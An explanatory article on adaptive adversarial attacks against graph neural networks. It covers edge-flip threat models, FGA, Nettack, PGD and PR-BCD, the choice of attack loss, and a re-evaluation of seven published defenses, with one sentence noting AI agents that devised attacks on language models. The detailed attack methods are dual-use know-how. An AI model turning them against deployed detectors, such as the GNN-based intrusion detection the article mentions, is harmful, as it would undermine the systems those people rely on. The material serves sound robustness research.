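# Adaptive attacks on graph neural networks, and why static attacks overstate robustness

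## Graph neural networks, edge perturbations and the two kinds of attack

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Scientific papers and the citations between them form a graph, for example. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbors. This helps when neighbors tend to be alike, but it also means that anyone who can add or delete a few edges may be able to change the network's predictions. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, and most of the early ones passed only static tests, which use attacks computed against a different, undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed against the defended model itself, with full knowledge of the defense.

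### One averaging step

The usual task is node classification, in which a model is given one large graph and the labels of a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. A standard test case is Cora, a citation graph with 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven subject classes. Each paper's features record which words it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their graph convolutional network (GCN) on 20 labeled papers per class. The GCN is still the simplest widely used GNN and the undefended baseline in most robustness research.

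The model reads the edges from an adjacency matrix $A$, a table with one row and one column per node, in which $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature table $X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with ones on the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbor. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of neighbor counts $d_i$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Without $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$, the layer roughly averages features over neighbors. Node $i$ adds up the features of each neighbor $j$ multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, though these multipliers need not sum to one. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers,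 which lets information travel two steps along the edges.

Take three papers, each with a single feature that is positive if its vocabulary sounds like biology and negative if it sounds like physics. Paper 1 has the value 1, paper 2 has 2 and paper 3 has −4. Papers 1 and 2 share an edge and paper 3 has none. Set $W$ to 1, leave out $\sigma$, and treat the output as the score for biology, with the score for physics fixed at zero. Papers 1 and 2 each have two neighbors, counting themselves, so the output for paper 1 is

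$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2 = 1.5$$

and the model correctly assigns it to biology. The margin of a node is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is also 1.5.

Now an attacker adds one edge, between papers 1 and 3. Paper 1 has three neighbors and the other two papers have two each, so the output for paper 1 becomes

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot 2+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot(-4)\approx -0.48$$

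The margin is now negative, so the model classifies paper 1 as physics, although the paper's text is unchanged. The output for paper 2 also falls, from 1.5 to 1.41, even though the attacker changed none of its edges. This happens because paper 1 has gained a neighbor, which reduces its weight in paper 2's average.

The effect also appears on larger graphs. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on a GCN trained on Cora, allowing one change per target. Each attack made the model misclassify 26% to 32% of the target nodes, all of which it had classified correctly before. A naive baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, without gradients, caused errors on 13%.

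### The attacker's problem

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break down into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For changes to edges, which the literature calls structure perturbations, the capability is usually a budget $\Delta$: the largest number of edges the attacker may flip, where a flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

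$$\max_{A'}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$$

$A'$ is the perturbed adjacency matrix, $f_\theta$ is the GNN with parameters $\theta$, $y$ holds the true labels, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is the attack loss, which should grow as the predictions get worse. $\|A'-A\|_0$ is the number of changed entries in the matrix. The limit is $2\Delta$ because changing an undirected edge changes two entries.

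The formula leaves open where $\theta$ comes from. In an evasion attack the defender trains the model on the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards, so $\theta$ stays fixed. In a poisoning attack the change comes first and the defender trains on the damaged graph. The parameters then depend on $A'$ themselves:

$$\theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(A',X),\,y\big)$$

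Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because each candidate perturbation leads to a different trained model. Which attack is more natural depends on how people use the GNN. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, and Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that a realistic attack there has to survive retraining. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive only after training, so evasion is the obvious threat.

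Attacks also differ in their goals. A local attack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes. The usual measure for a global attack is adversarial accuracy, the share of nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Local budgets are often set relative to the target's number of edges, because a few added edges affect a paper with two citations more than one with fifty.

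Zügner and colleagues, whose paper was the first study of such attacks on graph convolutional models, also separated the target node from the nodes whose edges the attacker can manipulate. A fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that stays out of reach. In the three-paper example, an attacker with no access to paper 1 could still connect papers 2 and 3, which would lower paper 1's margin from 1.5 to 1.32. The label would not change, which fits the intuition that indirect attacks are weaker. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attack that adds edges, in which compromised computers open harmless-looking connections to random machines and so alter the traffic graph that a GNN-based detector has to classify.

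The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the model, its parameters and the data, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model. The gray-box attacker of Ngo and colleagues is in between. It has the training data and labels and uses them to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one. A transfer attack computes a perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the real model.

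### Static and adaptive attacks

A static, or non-adaptive, attack ignores the defense. In graph research, this has usually meant a transfer attack with an undefended GCN as the surrogate. An adaptive attack optimizes against the defended model, including whatever filter, special layer or training trick makes up the defense.

Suppose we add a fourth paper with feature value −3 and no edges, and the defender now ignores every edge between papers whose features differ by more than 4.5. An attacker who works on the undefended GCN will pick paper 3 as the best new neighbor for paper 1, since that drives the margin to −0.48. The two papers differ by 5, so the defended model drops the edge, the margin stays at 1.5, and the defense looks perfect. An attacker who knows about the threshold connects paper 1 to paper 4 instead. These papers differ by only 4, so the defended model keeps the edge and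 the margin falls to about −0.07. The defended model was equally vulnerable in both tests, since each attacker could add one edge.

A model's true robustness is the share of nodes it would still classify correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Any actual attack finds a perturbation that is at most as damaging as the worst one, so the adversarial accuracy measured under that attack is an upper bound on true robustness. The weaker the attack, the looser the bound. A defense that only disrupts a particular attack raises the measured accuracy without changing the true robustness.

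A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a given prediction, so the share of nodes that are correct and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives an idea of how wide the gap between proofs and attacks can be, though for changes to node features rather than edges. With 12 changes allowed, its method could prove fewer than 55% of the nodes robust on Cora-ML, another version of the Cora citation data. It could prove some of the others vulnerable, and the share it could not decide was at most 30% on every dataset and budget.

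*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) introduced the first certificate for changes to the edges of a GNN's input. Attacks are still needed because certificates take a lot of computation and are not tight. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) represents every permitted edge flip as a yes-or-no variable and has a solver search for a combination that changes the prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the node is robust, and in principle the solver can decide every case. But the number of variables grows with the number of permitted flips, and the method can handle added edges only when the list of candidates is of moderate size. For most models and budgets, therefore, the evidence for robustness is that attacks have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on the strength of the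 attacks.

This is the main reason for giving the attacker full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that transfer attacks matter for security in practice, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything. A static test can therefore measure robustness against one kind of attacker, but it can't establish how the model fares in the worst case.

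### How image classification learned this

Research on image classifiers had faced the same problem some years earlier. Attackers there change pixels by amounts too small to notice, and by 2017 several groups had proposed detectors to flag such images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them. One method retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial handwritten digits computed against the original, unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm against the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the altered images were on average only about 10% further from the originals than before.

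*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a common reason why weak defenses survive attacks. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the input that increases the model's error fastest. A defense obfuscates the gradient if it hides this direction or makes it useless. It can do so with steps that have no derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attack can then fail even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Of nine defenses at one major 2018 conference, seven relied on this effect, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of them completely and one in part. To attack a defense that includes a step without a derivative, the attacker runs the defended model unchanged and replaces that step with a smooth approximation only when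 computing the gradient. The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

After this, adaptive testing became normal, and by 2020 nearly all new image defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, almost all of which had been tested adaptively by their designers. A typical mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Attacks can therefore be adaptive to different degrees, and a paper that reports an adaptive attack may still have run a poor one.

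Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was too strong even in 2020. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a fixed set of attacks that, without any tailoring, lowered the reported robustness in all but one of 49 cases. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026, AI agents working without human help had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

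Graph researchers were late to adopt adaptive testing. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost nobody who proposed a robust GNN had tested it against adaptive attacks, and that the defenses they re-examined were less robust than reported. As late as November 2026, *RGDM* (2026), which proposes a new graph defense, calls the static protocol "widely adopted" in the field and puts its own adaptive test in an appendix.

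### What is different about graphs

The image methods do not carry over directly. An image attacker can change every pixel slightly, and the gradient describes such small changes well, but an edge is either present or absent. The usual workaround is relaxation, which lets entries of the adjacency matrix take values between 0 and 1 while the attack computes gradients, and rounds them at the end. The gradient can then mislead about the effect of the full jump from 0 to 1. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows cases in which the gradient points the wrong way, and others in which two flips together have the opposite effect to each flip alone.

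Size is another difficulty. Real graphs are sparse. Cora has 5,429 edges out of about 3.67 million possible pairs, or roughly one in 675. A GCN can store only the existing edges, but an attacker who is allowed to add edges must also consider every missing pair. With a budget of 5% of the edges, or 271 flips, the number of possible perturbations on Cora has more than 1,200 digits. It is also unclear what counts as a small change, because people can't spot tampering in a large graph by eye as they can in a picture. Zügner and colleagues therefore also required the attacker to preserve the overall distribution of node degrees, while Mujkanovic and colleagues set only a budget.

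Nodes also depend on one another. Altering one photograph doesn't affect how the next is classified, whereas one flipped edge can affect every node within two steps in a two-layer GCN. Before 2018, as Zügner and colleagues point out, it was an open question whether this dependence would make predictions steadier, because each draws on many neighbors, or more vulnerable, because a single manipulation might spread. Neighbors improve accuracy on clean graphs, but under attack a few edges can push a GNN's accuracy below that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses only each node's own features. An MLP is somewhat less accurate on clean data, but changes to the edges can't affect it, so when a GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's, its user would do better to ignore the graph.

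## The undefended graph convolutional network: how a gradient attack on edges works

The plain GCN is the easiest model to attack because it has no defense and every operation in it has a usable derivative. Most adaptive attacks use the same algorithms as attacks on the plain GCN, with a few parts changed to suit the defense. The attacks below are all evasion attacks, though researchers often reuse the altered graphs for poisoning by training a new model on them.

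### One gradient for every flip

The fast gradient attack (FGA) computes a single gradient on the clean graph. For each pair of nodes, the derivative $\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}/\partial A_{ij}$ estimates how fast the attack loss would rise if the weight of that edge grew slightly. The attacker looks for a positive derivative where an edge is missing and a negative one where an edge exists. FGA ranks all pairs by

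$$(1-2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

and flips the $\Delta$ highest-ranked pairs at once. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend it for quick prototyping, before moving on to something stronger.

In the three-paper example, where paper 1 starts with a margin of 1.5, such an estimate is far from the effect of a full flip. The slope of that margin with respect to a new edge between papers 1 and 3 is −3.33, so a straight-line estimate puts the new margin at −1.83. The true value is −0.48, because the new edge also raises the neighbor counts of both papers, which reduces the weight of everything paper 1 receives. For deleting the edge between papers 1 and 2, the estimated fall of 0.25 is too small, since the true fall is 0.5. The gradient makes the addition look about 13 times as damaging as the deletion, when it is only four times as damaging.

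The gradient can even have the wrong sign. If a new, unconnected paper has the feature value 0.8, the gradient indicates that joining it to paper 1 would raise the margin by 0.07, but the margin actually falls by 0.02. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss on real data and also found that the two often disagreed in size and sometimes in sign.

FGA also scores every flip on the clean graph, so it ignores how flips affect one another. It may flip five edges to misclassify a node when one would have been enough. The obvious remedy is to flip one edge, recompute the gradient and repeat. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses this version and calls it greedy FGSM, after the fast gradient sign method for images.

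### Nettack

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, does without gradients for edges. It calculates the effect of each flip exactly, but on a simpler model. The attacker removes the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN, so that the class scores become

$$\hat A^2 X W,\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

with a single weight matrix $W$ learned on the clean graph. This linearized GCN is the surrogate model. The product $XW$ doesn't depend on the edges, so the attacker computes it once. For a target node $v$ with true class $y$, the score of a flip $e$ is the target's negative margin on the surrogate after that flip:

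$$s(e)=\max_{c\neq y}\big[\hat A_e^2XW\big]_{vc}-\big[\hat A_e^2XW\big]_{vy}$$

Here $\hat A_e$ is the normalized matrix after the flip. Nettack scores every permitted flip, carries out the best one, and repeats this on the changed graph until the budget runs out. Scoring is fast because it uses only row $v$ of $\hat A^2$, which is zero for all nodes more than two steps from the target. Zügner and colleagues also derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time.

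At each step, Nettack uses a statistical test with a deliberately strict threshold to limit changes to the degree distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this limit partly because earlier work had found that it hardly hinders the attacker.

The 2018 experiments used 40 target nodes per run: the ten that the surrogate classified most confidently, the ten it classified correctly by the smallest margin, and 20 chosen at random. The budget for changes was the target's degree plus two, and the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, Nettack cut the share of targets classified correctly from 90% to 1%. A gradient baseline left 3% correct, and random new edges to nodes of other classes left 61%. On a graph of links between political blogs, the gradient baseline was less effective than random edges, leaving 41% correct compared with 36%, while Nettack left 6%. Well-connected nodes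 were only slightly safer. Nettack left 0.3% correct among targets with one to five neighbors and 5% among those with a hundred or more. Nettack can also change node features, so some of this damage may come from those changes, though edge changes had the larger effect on the surrogate.

The altered graphs also caused errors in models quite different from the surrogate. On Cora-ML, a Column Network, another graph convolutional model, still classified 17% of the targets correctly, and DeepWalk, which uses the edges but not the features, classified 2% correctly. This made Nettack a convenient source of static attacks, since anyone proposing a defense could compute the perturbations once on the linearized GCN and reuse them on the new model. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that papers most often took their perturbations from Nettack or from Metattack, a related method that attacks the training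 process, and that many did not mention that they were transferring them. The practice continues in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which computes Nettack, FGA and two other attacks, PGD and PR-BCD, on a GCN surrogate.

### Trying every flip

An attacker who can run the real model doesn't need a surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues' greedy brute force attack tries every flip that touches the target or one of its neighbors, runs the model on each resulting graph, and keeps the flip with the highest attack loss. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. The attack needs no derivatives, so it adapts automatically to any model, including one with steps that block gradients.

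Brute force requires many model runs. In the version of Cora ML that Mujkanovic and colleagues use, which has 2,485 nodes, a target with four neighbors has 12,410 candidate flips, so four flips take up to about 50,000 runs. That is practical for one node in a small graph, and brute force was the most effective local attack across the models in their study. PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. A global attack would have to consider all 3.1 million pairs of nodes at every step, which means about 780 million runs for a budget of 253 flips.

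Brute force computes the effect of each single flip exactly, but it is still greedy. It can miss two flips that do damage only in combination, and it never undoes an earlier flip.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all candidate flips together and can change its mind about any of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted it to edges by giving each pair of nodes a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of flipping that pair. During the attack the GCN runs on a weighted graph:

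$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

A missing edge with $p_{ij}=0.3$ gets the weight 0.3, and an existing edge with the same value keeps a weight of 0.7. This relaxation makes the attack loss a smooth function of $p$ wherever the model is smooth.

The attack then repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step of size $\eta$,

$$a=p+\eta\,\nabla_p\,\ell_{\text{attack}}$$

which usually leaves some values outside the range from 0 to 1 and their sum above the budget. It then projects $a$ back, that is, it replaces $a$ by the nearest point at which every value lies between 0 and 1 and the sum is at most $\Delta$. If clipping each value to that range is enough to meet the budget, the projection stops there. Otherwise it subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every value before clipping,

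$$p_{ij}=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,a_{ij}-\mu)\big)$$

and chooses $\mu$ so that the sum is exactly $\Delta$. Suppose the budget is one flip and three candidates have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 after the gradient step. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and the new values are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. In a large attack there is no such easy arithmetic, so the program finds $\mu$ by bisection, halving the interval that contains it until the error is small enough. The subtraction makes the candidates compete: a flip keeps its probability only if its gradient outpaces $\mu$.

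Xu and colleagues ran 200 such steps. These produce a table of probabilities, which the last stage turns into a graph. They flipped each pair with probability $p_{ij}$, repeated this 20 times, discarded any graph that exceeded the budget, and kept the one that caused the most errors. When the probabilities add up to the budget, a sampled graph can easily exceed it, and in principle all 20 could. Geisler and colleagues therefore replace the first sample with the graph made by the $\Delta$ most probable flips, which always fits the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues collect 100 samples that fit the budget and keep the one with the highest attack loss.

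In the 2019 experiments, with a budget of 5% of the edges, PGD raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack raised it to 25.2%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, PGD raised the error rate from 28.9% to between 36% and 37%, depending on the loss, and the greedy attack raised it to 34.6%. Additional flips on Cora had a diminishing effect, with four times the budget giving an error rate of 40.2%.

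### The relaxation gap

PGD optimizes over weighted graphs, most of which no attacker could build. The relaxation gap is the difference between the damage PGD achieves on these weighted graphs and the damage that remains in a real graph.

If we add the fourth paper, with value −3, to the example and allow one flip, the most damaging whole edge joins papers 1 and 3 and gives paper 1 a margin of −0.48. In the relaxed problem, the attacker can instead give the edge to paper 3 a weight of 0.75 and the edge to paper 4 a weight of 0.25. This uses the same budget but lowers the margin to −0.55. Splitting the weight does more damage here because the first portion of a new edge's weight does more harm than the last.

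Sampling barely weakens the attack in this small example, because 56% of the draws contain only the edge to paper 3 and the attacker needs just one such draw. With hundreds of flips, PGD may spread its budget thinly over many pairs, and every draw then loses much of the effect. The model then looks robust even though a damaging graph exists within the budget. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error. Search methods such as EvA avoid it by scoring only discrete graphs.

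### What the attacker should maximize

Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so every gradient attack maximizes a smoother loss instead. Early attacks used cross-entropy, the loss that the GCN minimizes in training, but it is a poor choice for an attack.

Suppose two nodes in a two-class problem have margins of −4 and 0.2. The model gets the first wrong by a wide distance and the second only just right. The table gives four losses as functions of the margin $m$, along with their slopes, meaning how fast each loss rises as the margin falls.

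| Attack loss | Formula for two classes | Slope at $m=-4$ | Slope at $m=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Logit margin | $-m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | $\min(-m,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Tanh margin | $-\tanh(m)$ | 0.001 | 0.96 |

Suppose the attacker has one flip left, which can lower either margin by 0.5. Using it on the first node raises cross-entropy by 0.49, while using it on the second raises it by 0.26. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy will choose the first node, which is already misclassified, even though flipping the second node's edge would have caused a new error. With the tanh margin loss, the increases are 0.0004 and 0.49, so the attack chooses the second node.

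The logit margin, the difference between class scores before the model turns them into probabilities, does not favor either of the two nodes. This doesn't matter in a local attack, where the whole budget goes to one target, and Mujkanovic and colleagues prefer the margin for such attacks. Cross-entropy can mislead even in a local attack when there are three or more classes. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.49 and 0.01, the node is close to being misclassified. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a higher cross-entropy but leave the true class with a larger lead.

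In some of the global attacks that Geisler and colleagues ran, the cross-entropy kept rising while accuracy first fell and then climbed back almost to its level on the clean graph. They argue that a good loss should favor nodes close to the decision boundary, and they prove that attacking the closest nodes first is optimal if nodes don't interfere with one another and a larger margin always takes more flips to overcome. Neither assumption holds exactly, but many nodes were easy to misclassify. On Cora ML, a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins.

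One fix is to drop nodes from the loss once the model misclassifies them, which works well for greedy attacks but badly for PGD. The Carlini–Wagner loss does this, as does masked cross-entropy, which averages only over nodes that are still classified correctly. Once a node crosses the boundary, the edge flips that moved it there no longer receive any gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their probabilities. After a few steps the node drifts back to the correct side and the attack has to push it across again. The tanh margin avoids this because its slope is still 0.96 at a margin of −0.2, so it keeps pushing the node well past the boundary before the gradient fades.

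Geisler and colleagues measured these accuracies, in percent, for a GCN on Cora ML after PGD with each loss. Without an attack, the accuracy was 82.7%.

| Budget (share of edges) | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

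At a budget of 1%, the tanh margin lowered the model's accuracy by 3.0 points, while cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.2. The ratio between the two drops shrank as the budget grew, which makes sense because wasted flips matter less when the attacker has many. For the greedy gradient attack, the best loss was masked cross-entropy. With a 10% budget, it lowered accuracy to 64.1%, a drop about twice as large as with cross-entropy.

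With each attack using its best loss, the greedy attack therefore did slightly better than PGD on this GCN. In the later, broader comparison by Mujkanovic and colleagues, PGD was the dominant global evasion attack. The loss mattered more on this GCN than the choice between the two algorithms, so a paper that reports a "PGD attack" without naming the loss omits much of what determines the attack's strength.

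The ranking of losses also depends on the model under attack, so the loss that works best against the GCN does not necessarily produce the best static attack on another model. When Geisler and colleagues transferred the same PGD perturbations on Cora ML to models that average neighbors more robustly, cross-entropy matched or beat the tanh margin at budgets of 5% and up.

### Why large graphs are a problem

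PGD needs a variable and a gradient for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. Cora ML, in the version with 2,485 nodes, has 5,069 edges and about 3.1 million possible ones, and a budget of 5% allows 253 flips. A graphics processor handles this easily. (Another version of Cora ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, is the one behind the results of Zügner and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues, so percentages from different papers are not strictly comparable.)

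The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, as the next table shows for the graphs common in robustness research. The last three graphs come from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of larger datasets. The memory figures assume four bytes per entry of the full adjacency matrix.

| Graph | Nodes | Possible edges | Full adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 2.2 million | 18 MB |
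| Cora ML | 2,485 | 3.1 million | 25 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 194 million | 1.6 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 14.3 billion | 115 GB |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 3.0 trillion | 24 TB |
| ogbn-papers100M | 111 million | 6.2 quadrillion | 49 PB |

An attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix, because the program also has to store gradients and intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues estimate that it takes around 20 GB for PubMed and about 1 TB for ogbn-arxiv. The GCN has to store only the existing edges, which take up 23 MB for ogbn-arxiv. As a result, until 2021 researchers could train GNNs on large graphs but could hardly test their robustness, and most of what they knew about it came from citation graphs with a few thousand papers.

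### PR-BCD

Geisler and colleagues got around this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The budget allows only a few flips, so almost all the probabilities in PGD end up at zero, and there is little point in storing them. PR-BCD works on a random subset of pairs, called a block, and repeatedly replaces the pairs that prove useless.

1. Choose a block size $b$ larger than the budget, draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random, and give each a flip probability close to zero.
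2. Run the GNN on the existing edges plus the weighted changes in the block, and compute the attack loss.
3. Take a gradient step on the $b$ probabilities.
4. Project them so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $\Delta$, exactly as in PGD.
5. Keep the pairs whose probability is above zero and replace the others with fresh random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, discard the lowest values so that half the block is new.
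6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and continue with smaller gradient steps, so that the probabilities can settle.
7. Go back to the round with the highest loss and sample real graphs from its probabilities, as in PGD.

The extra memory this needs, beyond what the GNN uses, grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. If the block contained every pair of nodes, steps 2 to 4 would be PGD.

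On a large graph, a random block misses most edges, including most of the harmful ones. The attack still works because many edges do nearly equal harm to a GNN, and the attacker needs only some of them. For ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues used blocks of 10 million node pairs, or 0.07% of the total, and replaced pairs for 400 rounds. Even if every round had used an entirely new block, the attack would have covered at most 28% of the pairs. On small graphs, a wide range of block sizes did about as well as full PGD. On larger ones, a small block weakened the attack, but running more rounds made up for at least part of the loss.

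On Cora ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. On ogbn-arxiv it needed 4.3 GB of memory where PGD would have needed about 1 TB, and each round took about 1.6 seconds. On ogbn-products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about what an MLP achieves.

Local attacks on large graphs were even more effective. With a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, PR-BCD succeeded against 38% of targets for a GCN on Cora ML and 92% on ogbn-arxiv. Geisler and colleagues scaled the local attack to ogbn-papers100M by attacking PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated averaging over neighbors with a single weighted average over the most relevant nodes. With the same relative budget, about 90% of the attacks succeeded. Each attack used blocks of 2,500 candidates for 30 rounds, so it examined at most 75,000 of the 111 million nodes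 it could have connected to the target.

These experiments also show that attacking through a surrogate is less effective, even when the real model has no defense. SGA, an earlier attack designed for large graphs, computes its flips on a linearized GCN. On ogbn-arxiv with the same budget, it succeeded against 83% of targets when the victim was the linearized model, close to PR-BCD's 91%. When the victim was an ordinary GCN, SGA succeeded against only 58%, while PR-BCD, which attacked that GCN directly, reached 92%. SGA also searches only part of the graph, which may explain the 8-point gap on the linearized model, but most of the 34-point gap on the ordinary GCN appears only after the flips are transferred.

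Geisler and colleagues also describe a greedy version, GR-BCD, which flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and then draws a new block. It has no learning rate to tune and can use smaller blocks. Against the GCN in the Cora ML test, it was slightly stronger than PR-BCD, at 62.2%. But it rarely reverses a flip once made, a limitation they expect to matter more against models other than the GCN.

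Both versions, like PGD and FGA, depend on an informative gradient. If a model deletes suspicious edges by a fixed rule before averaging, the gradient for every deleted edge is zero and can't guide the attack.

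## The 2022 re-evaluation of seven defenses

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks on seven well-known GNN defenses to find out how much of their reported robustness would remain under a stronger test. They presented the results at NeurIPS 2022. Measured robustness fell by about 40% on average, and almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended GCN.

### Choosing the defenses

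Mujkanovic and colleagues first collected 49 papers from major conferences and journals that proposed a robust GNN. They sorted these by whether the defense changes the graph, the training or the architecture. They then picked one defense from most categories, usually the most cited, and preferred those with public code.

| What the defense changes | Papers | Chosen defense | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
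| Graph, without using labels | 7 | Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little |
| | | SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its broad patterns |
| Graph, using labels | 4 | ProGNN | Learns new edge weights along with the GNN's parameters |
| Training, on attacked inputs or similar | 10 | None | |
| Training, by other means | 10 | GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data and penalizes inconsistent predictions |
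| Architecture, edge weights set by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard | Filters out edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer |
| Architecture, probabilistic edge weights | 6 | RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Architecture, robust averaging | 4 | Soft Median | Replaces the average over neighbors with a smooth version of the median |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | None | |

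Two of the seven defenses come from the first category because its two most popular approaches rely on unrelated principles. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose all seven before running any experiments and reported the results for each, so they could not have selected only the defenses that failed.

Many defenses in the survey began with a study of the edges that one attack, often Nettack, adds. Their designers noticed a property that sets these edges apart, such as joining nodes with dissimilar features, and built a filter for it. An attacker who knows about the filter can search among the edges that pass it. Other designers added terms to the training loss to encourage robustness, and an attacker can add the same terms to the attack loss.

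SVD-GCN and Soft Median were among the few defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured even lower robustness for both.

### Data, settings and tuning

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, the two most common graphs in this literature. Mujkanovic and colleagues split each graph at random five times, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tested every defense against all four combinations of local or global attack and evasion or poisoning, even if its designers had considered only one.

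Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with a single neighbor to nodes with 15 to 25. Each local attack could change up to twice as many edges as its target had neighbors.

Several defenses were fragile with their published settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore searched for settings that made each defense more robust to adaptive attacks while keeping the same accuracy on the clean graph. They did the same for the GCN. Otherwise, a defense could beat the GCN only because the GCN was poorly configured. They also repeated all the experiments with the original settings to check that the tuning had helped.

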